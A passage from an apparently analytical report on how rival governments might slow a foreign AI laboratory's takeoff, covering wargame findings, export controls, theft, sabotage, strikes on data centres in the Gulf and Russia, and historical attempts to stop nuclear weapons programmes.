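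Players first had to judge whether China could keep to its timetable and whether the American company really had what it claimed. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage, which is close to asking whether it would have a decisive strategic advantage. This question came up so late that it is a bad sign for premise two, because a real government would have to answer it before deciding whether the threat was worth a fight.

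Many of the remedies players discussed were ways to speed up AI development. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and saw chances to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. The cadets and staff at West Point who thought that blocking AI would only help foreigners had the same instinct.

Beliefs about AI went together with different recommendations, as Predd and colleagues describe:

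| What a player believed | What the player tended to favour |
|---|---|
| Being first brings a lasting advantage | A more aggressive response, even at some cost to stability with China |
| Falling behind China is worse than the danger from AI itself | Countering China's progress or speeding up America's |
| AI itself is the greater danger | Giving up some of the lead for an understanding with China |

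This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that expectations about AI matter more than the technology. It is weaker evidence that changing someone's beliefs would change what they recommend, because a player who already distrusted China might have been quicker both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend aggressive action.

Players who favoured an aggressive response also thought it would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. In the earlier example, the warning window lasted only four months if research ran ten times faster. If normal procedures take longer than the warning window, a government has to choose between acting too late and acting without the checks that might catch a false alarm.

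Other scenarios in the *Infinite Potential* series deal with different crises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises about a pandemic caused by the accidental escape of an AI-generated virus. Their 119 participants included senior government officials. These exercises offer little evidence about a rival's takeoff, but they show that the first AI crisis officials face may be an accident or an attack by someone else. A government busy with a pandemic would have less attention for a foreign AI laboratory.

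Two Moonshots provides limited evidence about intervention. Its players advise an American president, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would react, even in the turn when an American company claims AGI. Six runs are also too few to measure how often a group would choose force. If none of the six groups did, the true rate could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes the groups are a random sample of future governments, which they aren't.

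### Games with more than one side

In Intelligence Rising, an older role-playing game, players take several sides, acting as governments and AI companies and making decisions over several simulated years as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Races between players tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a lead is of little use if others can steal the technology.

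These patterns come from the organizers' memories, not from an experiment, and the organizers also wrote the rules. Players will steal if the rules make theft easy, and if the rules include a technology that wins the game, they will fear whoever is about to get it. The games are more useful for finding possibilities that planners have overlooked. For instance, someone who thinks only about missiles might not consider repeated theft as a response.

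*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) is a written scenario, although its authors also ran tabletop exercises. In the story, Chinese spies steal an advanced American model, both governments consider force as the American project speeds up, and the takeoff goes ahead anyway. This shows one way opposition might fail to stop a takeoff, but it isn't evidence that events would go that way, because the authors chose what every government did.

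Even an exercise with the right people may not predict what they do later. In September 1964 senior American officials, including the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, took part in a war game called Sigma II-64, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give in. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign the following March. The real officials had allies to reassure, an enemy that kept attacking and a president who didn't want to look weak, pressures that players in an exercise don't fully feel. Real pressure can also make leaders more cautious than players, who can recommend a strike on a nuclear power without facing retaliation.

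The exercise that Stokes recommends would be most useful if it tested who must approve an attack, what evidence they would demand, and how long the process takes. Its organizers would also need to decide whether to publish the results. If the exercise showed that Washington could act in time, China might take the threat more seriously, but it might also hide its laboratories better. China would have less to fear if the officials turned out to be unable to agree.

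## What rivals could do, from sanctions to military strikes

Officials who decided to stop a takeoff would have to choose a goal as well as a method. If they interrupted a training run, the laboratory would lose whatever work it hadn't saved. Destroying its chips or power supply would do more harm, because the laboratory would have less computing power for later runs until it replaced them. Erasing what the laboratory has learned would do the most harm, but that knowledge is in files that anyone can copy and in the heads of the staff.

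Interrupting a training run does little by itself, because laboratories expect interruptions. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected failures stopped training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Meta restarted from saved copies and still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. To cause a long delay, an attacker would have to damage something that takes longer to replace than a few hours of lost computation.

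### American chip controls

Trade restrictions are the mildest form of pressure, and the United States has used them against Chinese AI since October 2022. Companies need a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines for making them. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can't supply China instead. No other country could do this alone, because American companies design nearly all the chips that the leading laboratories use.

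The controls have left Chinese laboratories short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it knew of, and China about 15%. The effect on Chinese models looks smaller. By Epoch's count, the best ones have trailed the best American models by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. These figures don't isolate the effect of the controls, since American companies also spend far more on data centres. But they suggest that a country that is behind can still compete when a chip shortage slows it down.

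The controls also have gaps. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded to the first rules by making the H800, a version for China with slower connections between chips. It stayed legal until October 2023, and DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 of them. Smugglers bring in better chips. CNAS researchers estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In 2025, an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If both figures are right, smugglers were supplying AI chips on almost the same scale as Huawei. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries' data centres.

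The United States has loosened its chip controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a far more powerful chip than the rules had allowed until then, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Under conditions the Commerce Department set in January 2026, officials review each application, an independent US laboratory tests the chips, and China can receive at most half the volume that American customers buy. The Chinese government then hesitated, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In February Nvidia said that the US government had approved small quantities, but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them yet and didn't know whether China would let them in. The US government worries about Chinese AI but also wants American companies to make money, so the controls may not stay at full strength for the years they need to work.

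Chip licences also give Washington leverage over countries that might help China. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. A July 2026 rule lets the country's two main AI computing companies, G42 and Core42, buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that they lose this right unless they have become American companies, and EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't explain what that involves.

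Export controls on chips work poorly against a takeoff that has already begun, because they block new purchases but leave the laboratory with the chips it has. If the leading laboratory's computing power normally doubles every year, a year without new chips would leave it with half of what it planned, but it could still run everything it ran before. China also has much less power to restrict the United States this way than the reverse, since no leading American laboratory depends on Chinese chips.

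### Materials, machines and Taiwan

China's leverage is in raw materials. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into the strong magnets that motors, hard drives and chipmaking machines need. It also produces almost all of the world's gallium, which is used in some specialized chips. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Ford stopped production at a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it couldn't get enough magnets.

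That October Beijing announced much broader rules. Foreign companies would have needed its permission to sell some products that contained even traces of Chinese rare earths, and officials would have reviewed sales for use in advanced chips case by case. Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later. China then suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended some of its own export restrictions. So China can get concessions on trade within weeks by threatening the wider economy. It is much more doubtful that such a threat could get an American president to give up superintelligence. A data centre that is already running also needs few new rare-earth magnets.

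Four partners of the United States control other steps in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in the printing. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory that AI chips use, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips. The Netherlands and Japan joined the campaign against China in 2023 by restricting their own exports.

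Together, the four could in theory cut off supplies to an American project that frightened them. But they depend on the United States for defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts. Stockpiles would also weaken the effect of a cutoff. When Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korean factories kept running on their reserves and found other suppliers.

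China could disrupt the same supply by blockading Taiwan. The island generates nearly half of its electricity from natural gas and stores less than two weeks' worth, so its chip factories might have to close soon after gas shipments stopped. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but it has relied on plants in Taiwan to package many of them. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would reduce the world's output by about 5% in the first year, China's by about 9%, and the United States' by about 3%.

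A blockade would gain Beijing very little in a fast takeoff. In the earlier example of research running ten times faster, the warning window was only four months. After four months without new chips, a leader whose computing power normally doubles in a year would have about a fifth less than planned. The shortfall would be smaller if it had stockpiled chips. A blockade would matter much more if the takeoff needed new hardware, or if China imposed it years in advance. But acting that early would mean risking a war with the United States over a takeoff that might never happen.

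### Theft

A rival that steals a laboratory's work may stop the takeoff from being unilateral, even though the theft doesn't slow the laboratory down. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, he had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while becoming involved with Chinese start-ups. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and read staff discussions of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems that held its models.

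Rivals could also train their own models on the outputs of a publicly available one, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Stealing the model itself would be worth far more. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. But the thief would also need people who understand how to improve the model and enough chips to run it.

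Governments have long spied on one another without going to war over it, so stealing the leader's model carries less risk than any other covert measure. The usual response is tighter security, which makes the next theft harder and hides more of the laboratory's work from the rival. After a successful theft, the knowledge can't be erased, because nobody, including the leader, can destroy every copy of the model.

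### Sabotage

A saboteur might shut down a laboratory's computers, delete its files, damage its equipment or corrupt its results without anyone noticing. Shutdowns and deletions tend to cause large but short disruptions. In December 2023 Russian hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's biggest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers. The company restored service in about eight days. A laboratory with good backups could probably recover its files at least as quickly, though it might want to check them for tampering before using them.

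Damage to equipment lasts longer because laboratories must compete with other customers for replacement chips, and some heavy electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive. Physical sabotage would delay a laboratory by months instead of days, but it could also kill people and would leave much clearer evidence of an attack.

Corrupted results might cause the longest delay if the laboratory didn't notice them. Researchers would draw false conclusions from their experiments and build on them. In Burtsev's model, this would lower R, the reproduction number for AI research, because fewer gains would survive testing. If R is 1.05 and corruption removes a tenth of those gains, R falls to 0.945, below the threshold of 1, and the takeoff fizzles out. If R is 2, the same damage leaves it at 1.8 and the takeoff continues. Such sabotage would therefore work best early, when outsiders find it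 hardest to tell whether a takeoff has begun. It could also backfire, since a laboratory that missed the problem might release a faulty model that harmed people in the attacker's own country.

Large computer systems fail so often that a laboratory may not realize it has been attacked. A nervous government might also blame a foreign state for an ordinary breakdown. Even when an attack is obvious, it may be hard to tell who was responsible. Explosions broke the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea in September 2022. German investigators later accused a group of Ukrainians, Kyiv denied involvement, and no government responded with force.

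Saboteurs can't always control how far the damage spreads. In 2017 Russian military hackers released destructive software in Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. American officials estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Damage on that scale to American or Chinese companies during a takeoff would be hard for either government to ignore.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone struck near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS handled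 work for the American military there, which AWS declined to discuss.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, kilometres apart, so that the others can take over if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which was more than the system could handle. Several large banks and the delivery platform Careem reported disruptions. Fire suppression systems also caused water damage in some places. AWS restored some functions by changing software, but Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reports that others had to wait for repairs to the buildings.

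Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf had little effect elsewhere. AWS has 39 regions, and AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the disruption as local and limited, unlike earlier software failures that caused outages around the world. AP also reported that the sites' guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep out intruders and offered no protection from missiles.

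The damage was lasting. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it couldn't recover data and resources held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that, six and a half months after the attack, AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones and planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

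Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to move elsewhere after the first zone was damaged in March, and that most did so before the region shut down in April. The drones put buildings out of use for more than half a year, but most of the work done in them could continue in another country. A laboratory under attack would try to move its research too, and would succeed if it could find enough spare chips.

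EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, despite the fighting and much higher insurance costs. One project, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster for OpenAI and its partners and the first phase of a much larger campus in Abu Dhabi. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that they said showed its location. The location was not public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it was near an air base that hosts American troops.

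Officials in the Emirates are redesigning the campus, according to the same Reuters report. They will probably spread most of its planned five gigawatts across the country, and are considering underground halls, drone and missile interceptors, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42, which leads the project, said work was going as planned. Reuters couldn't find out how much the changes would cost or how long they would take. But if Iran attacked again, its targets might be much better protected than they were the first time.

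### Ukraine's attacks on Yandex

Ukraine's attacks on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, more closely resembled an attack on an AI laboratory. Between 8 and 11 October 2026, drones hit three of its five data centres. Benson (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that the sites at Sasovo and Vladimir stopped working completely, while the one near Kaluga lost part of its equipment. Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers. It said in 2021 that two of them were at Sasovo (bdnews24, *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia*, 2026). Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) counts five Russian sites hit in all, including one belonging to the bank Sber and one to the social network VKontakte.

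Reports conflict on whether the three supercomputers were damaged. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing an investigation by the publication T-invariant, claims that all three were out of action indefinitely. It says that soot got into the servers, that cleaning them could take up to half a year, and that replacing ruined chips would take years because of sanctions. The Russian business site Inc. Russia reports that all three escaped damage and are now at new sites. Ukrainian media have a reason to play up the damage, and Yandex has a reason to play it down. If the Russian version is right, Yandex lost some training time but little of its AI capacity.

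Yandex's ordinary services recovered quickly. The newspaper Vedomosti reported that their main functions were all working again by 29 October. By 10 November the company had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) quotes the company as saying it couldn't recover the rest because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. A laboratory that thought its model could decide the balance of power would be very unlikely to keep only one copy.

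Kyiv said it was retaliating for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Ukraine is moving digital infrastructure underground in response, and Yandex is spreading its services over more sites. Russia and Ukraine, like Iran, were already at war, so their attacks are better evidence that data centres are fragile than that a country at peace would bomb one.

### What it would take to stop a laboratory

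An American or Chinese laboratory would be harder to reach than a data centre in the Gulf. The largest American sites are thousands of kilometres from China, which has few ways to hit them except with missiles that could be mistaken for nuclear ones. The United States has more long-range conventional weapons, but its aircraft and missiles would have to get past Chinese air defences. Distant targets can still be hit. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to destroy bombers at several air bases, one of them in Siberia.

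The largest AI training runs are concentrated targets. They link tens of thousands of chips or more, often on a single campus, whereas a cloud company spreads its customers over many regions. A few successful strikes on such sites could stop the biggest runs for months. The laboratory might still be able to continue with smaller models and experiments, which are much easier to divide among scattered sites.

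Destroying every copy of an AI model is harder than destroying most of the computers that run it. Suppose a laboratory has ten equal sites with a copy of its model at each, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying any given site, independently of the others. On average, the attack destroys 90% of the laboratory's computing power, but the chance that it destroys every copy is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. Storing ten more copies in other places that are just as vulnerable would cost almost nothing and lower that chance to 12%. The chance falls to zero if the laboratory also has a copy that the attacker doesn't know about.

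Surviving staff would also remember which methods worked, so they could rebuild much faster than they first built, without repeating the failed experiments. To prevent this, an attacker would have to kill or capture the researchers, many of whom live in ordinary cities. Even then, researchers at other companies would probably know some of the same methods.

Rebuilding the lost computing power takes longer. If the laboratory had a tenth of its computing power left and doubled it every year, it would need 3.3 years to recover. Its government could make this much faster by assigning it other companies' computers. An American president might use the Defense Production Act to do so. If the laboratory had owned a quarter of the country's AI chips, the rest of the industry would still have three times as many as the laboratory had owned. To prevent the government from reassigning them, the attacker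 would have to bomb most of the country's large data centres, which banks, hospitals and the armed forces also depend on.

An attacker could cause a longer delay by combining measures. If China destroyed the leading American clusters while it blockaded Taiwan, American companies would struggle to replace the chips. This might delay a takeoff by years, even one driven mostly by better software. But China would then be fighting a major war against a nuclear power, and the surviving American laboratories would probably have more money and military protection.

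### The measures compared

The table assumes that the leader is a large American or Chinese laboratory that already has many chips. Entries in italics are judgements, and the others follow from the cases above or from the nature of the measure. "Escalation" means the risk of war between the two states.

| Measure | Who could best use it | How soon it takes effect | Likely delay to the leader | Deniability | Risk of escalation |
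|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips | United States | Months to years | *Little at first, a year or more if rules hold* | None | *Low* |
| Controls on materials | China | Weeks to months | *Little unless it lasts for years* | None | *Low* |
| Withholding chipmaking machines, memory or chemicals | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Months to years | *Little at first, a year or more once stocks run out* | None | *Low* |
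| Blockade of Taiwan | China | Days for exports, months for data centres | *Little in a fast software takeoff, a year or more if new chips are essential* | None | *Very high* |
| Theft of models | States with skilled spies | Unpredictable | None, but the rival catches up | *High* | *Low* |
| Sabotage of computers and files | States with skilled hackers | Minutes to days once the attacker has access | *Days to weeks* | *Medium to high* | *Medium* |
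| Hidden corruption of research | States with skilled hackers or insiders | *Weeks to months* | *Months if nobody finds it* | *High until someone finds it* | *Medium* |
| Sabotage of equipment | States with agents or hackers in place | *Weeks to months of preparation* | *Weeks to months* | *Medium* | *High* |
| Strikes on a few sites | United States, China, Russia | Hours once forces are ready | *Weeks to months* | *Almost none* | *Very high* |
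| Strikes on most large sites | United States, China, Russia | *Days to weeks* | *A year or more* | None | *Extreme* |

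## Past attempts to stop a rival's nuclear weapons programme

The closest precedents for intervening against a rival's AI project come from nuclear weapons programmes, because no government has yet bombed a foreign AI laboratory to keep it from reaching superintelligence first. Since the 1940s, several governments have learned that an enemy was working on an atomic bomb and have had to decide whether to attack the project, sabotage it or tolerate it.

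### The United States and the Soviet bomb

From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the only atomic bombs and knew that the Soviet Union wanted its own. The military historian Gian Gentile describes how the idea of preventive war spread among American planners in those years. Its supporters were often cryptic about it, because striking first went against a strong American ideal.

In August 1950 US Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a public speech calling for a war to compel the Soviet Union to cooperate for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

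In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that consideration of preventive war reached as high as the president. Officials worried that the American nuclear lead would lose its value once the Soviet Union had enough bombs to devastate the United States. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had formally rejected preventive war.

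The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when the odds were most in its favour. In June 1950 it had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. The Soviet Union could reach America only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships. But a military committee had concluded in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

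Fear of war rose after the first Soviet nuclear test. The chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the US official Paul Nitze, reports that he thought war considerably more likely in early 1950 than the previous autumn. But the strategy paper his team wrote that spring rejected a first strike and recommended a large military build-up.

### The United States and the Chinese bomb

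China looked like an easier target in the early 1960s. It had no nuclear weapons and only a few nuclear sites, and it had quarrelled with its Soviet ally. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what Presidents Kennedy and Johnson considered doing about China's programme.

One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the decade. Officials feared that China's neighbours would give in to Beijing and that other countries would want bombs too. In April 1963 the US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff listed measures ranging from sabotage and blockade to air strikes and the use of a small nuclear weapon. But in their covering note they called overt force unrealistic, and they thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether China backed down or any war spread.

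Kennedy therefore had his envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in July about action against China. Khrushchev refused to discuss it and said that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons. In September Kennedy asked the son of Taiwan's ruler whether planes could carry 300 to 500 commandos to the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

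Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did most to undermine the case for attack. He argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces would remain vastly superior. In a 1964 study of the military options, he concluded that bombing might miss undiscovered sites and would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years. He also thought China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, complained that a paper based on this work "defused the issue too much".

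On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's top advisers decided that letting China test was better than an unprovoked American attack, and he agreed. He was running for re-election as the peace candidate, with the vote seven weeks away. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more, without success. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

American intelligence had misjudged when China would test a bomb and what material it would use. Its analysts assumed that China would use plutonium and mistook part of the Baotou complex for a plutonium reactor. On 26 August they predicted that the test would come after the end of the year. China tested 51 days later, using enriched uranium. A raid on Baotou alone would have left intact the plant at Lanzhou, which had been making bomb-grade uranium since January and which the Americans thought was behind schedule. Spy planes and satellites had photographed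 both places. An intelligence service could make a similar mistake if it watched a rival's data centres while the important progress was in the rival's algorithms.

It is hard to tell which consideration mattered most in 1964. An attack looked risky and unlikely to work for long, but US officials had also come to believe that they could live with a Chinese bomb. A government that thought a rival was about to dominate it would face the same military obstacles, but it would not believe that it could live with the outcome.

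### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

By 1969 China had a few nuclear weapons, and now Moscow was considering a strike. In March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), the Soviet Union then alternated offers of talks with nuclear threats, and moved bombers to Siberia and Mongolia, where their crews practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites.

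In August 1969 a KGB officer, Boris Davydov, asked an American diplomat over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) includes the American record of the conversation and notes that Davydov may have been trying to frighten China, testing the American reaction to a real plan, or both.

The Americans disagreed about how seriously to take it. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* that month, the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that there was "some chance" of a strike and that the Soviet Union had reasons to act soon, before the Chinese arsenal grew. Secretary of State William Rogers put the chance at well below one half. His department doubted that a strike would destroy every Chinese weapon, expected China to rebuild and saw a substantial risk of a long war. Henry Kissinger,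 the national security adviser, thought the Soviets would not ask such questions lightly.

The Soviet Union never struck, and although its threats helped bring China to talks about the border, China kept its nuclear weapons. Gerson explains that China had little confidence in its small nuclear force and relied mainly on its huge population and its readiness for a long conventional war. A country can therefore be very hard to attack even when its nuclear weapons are few and unreliable.

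### Pakistan and North Korea

India came close to attacking Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid and then called it off at the last minute. Officials worried about international condemnation, and Pakistan was considering attacks on Indian nuclear sites. In 1988 the two countries signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992.

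In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon. Inspectors had found signs that North Korea was hiding plutonium, and American intelligence thought the country might already have enough for one or two bombs. Defense Secretary William Perry later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". They thought they could destroy the site, but North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. Military planners expected about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days of a war.

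Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June and helped open the way to a deal. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors that were harder to use for weapons. The freeze lasted eight years, though North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment meanwhile. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. France had supplied the reactor for research, and international inspectors were monitoring it. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian and destroyed the main facility of Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate.

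Scholars disagree about whether the raid kept Iraq from getting a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without firmly deciding to build a bomb, and that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. After the raid, Saddam Hussein began a secret weapons programme with far more staff and money. Losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower route, uranium enrichment, but ten years later it was close to being able to build a bomb.

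American bombing in the 1991 Gulf War damaged much of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme but missed some sites, partly because the United States didn't know about them. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors found and dismantled most of the rest. They had a freedom to search that neither the United States nor China would ever grant unless it had been defeated.

Syria's case went better for the attacker. In 2007 Israel discovered a nearly finished reactor there, built with North Korean help, and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the US Air Force could easily do so but expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel bombed the reactor itself that September and did not officially acknowledge the attack for more than ten years. Its silence let Syria's government deny losing a reactor and avoid retaliating. Syria bulldozed the site and is not known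 to have started again.

In both cases Israel had to destroy only one building, and neither country was close to having a bomb. To act as early against an AI laboratory, a rival would have to move before anyone could be sure of a takeoff.

### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Iran's programme was much harder to stop because it had several sites, some of them underground. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 and early 2010. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the wider campaign had delayed Iran by a year and a half to two years. But Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's uranium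 enrichment capacity grew over the same period. The worm also spread to computers around the world, which led security researchers to expose it in 2010.

Sabotage on this scale didn't start a war, even though Iran strongly suspected who was responsible. That supports the earlier judgement that covert sabotage is less risky than missiles. The sabotage took years to prepare, and the attackers had to know exactly which machines Iran was using.

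On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists. The United States joined nine days later and dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a small salvo at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June.

The attack set back Iran's nuclear programme but made what remained harder to monitor. Estimates of the damage varied widely. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at only a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said in July that it was one to two years, and probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought that Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Before the attack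 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors could no longer verify where this uranium was, and Iran had suspended cooperation with them in July.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first ceasefire. The 2025 estimates of how long the earlier strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme are therefore out of date, and the new bombing suggests that neither government believed those strikes had stopped it for good. Iran retaliated more widely the second time, including against the Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

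### Which programmes get attacked

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected data on every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen actual attacks since 1941 on states without nuclear weapons, and only a handful of those happened outside an ongoing war.

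Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme, or consider doing so, if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states had conflicting foreign policy interests. They found little sign that expected retaliation or international condemnation deterred governments. Another team reran the study's data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases or the interpretation.

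The finding on retaliation seems to conflict with the American decisions on China and North Korea, where Fuhrmann himself says the expected military consequences helped to prevent an attack. This may be because the study looks at whether states seriously considered attacking as well as whether they attacked. Fear of retaliation may not stop a frightened government from drawing up plans, but it may still stop it from carrying them out. The statistics are also limited to states that had no nuclear weapons, so they can't show that a nuclear arsenal fails to deter.

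The table compares the main cases.

| Target | Main means of retaliation | What the other side did | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Army in Europe, later nuclear weapons | United States built up its own forces | None |
| China, 1960–64 | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases | United States let the test happen | None |
| China, 1969 | Long land war, a few nuclear weapons | Soviet Union threatened a strike | None |
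| Pakistan, 1980s | Attacks on Indian nuclear sites | India called off a raid | None |
| North Korea, 1994 | Artillery near Seoul | United States made a deal | Plutonium production frozen for eight years |
| Iraq, 1981 | Little, because it was fighting Iran | Israel bombed the reactor | Slower route, but a larger secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Missiles | Israel bombed the reactor | No known attempt to rebuild |
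| Iran, around 2010 | Missiles and allied militias | Covert sabotage | Disputed, at most about two years |
| Iran, 2025 | Missiles, with weakened allies | Israel and the United States bombed it | Estimates from months to two years |

No government in these cases bombed the nuclear programme of a state that already had nuclear weapons. The clearest exception outside the table is Iraq, which fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War and missed. Ukraine attacked a nuclear power's forces, though not its weapons programme, when it destroyed Russian bombers in June 2025. Iraq and Ukraine were already at war, so they had less to lose than a government that would be starting one.

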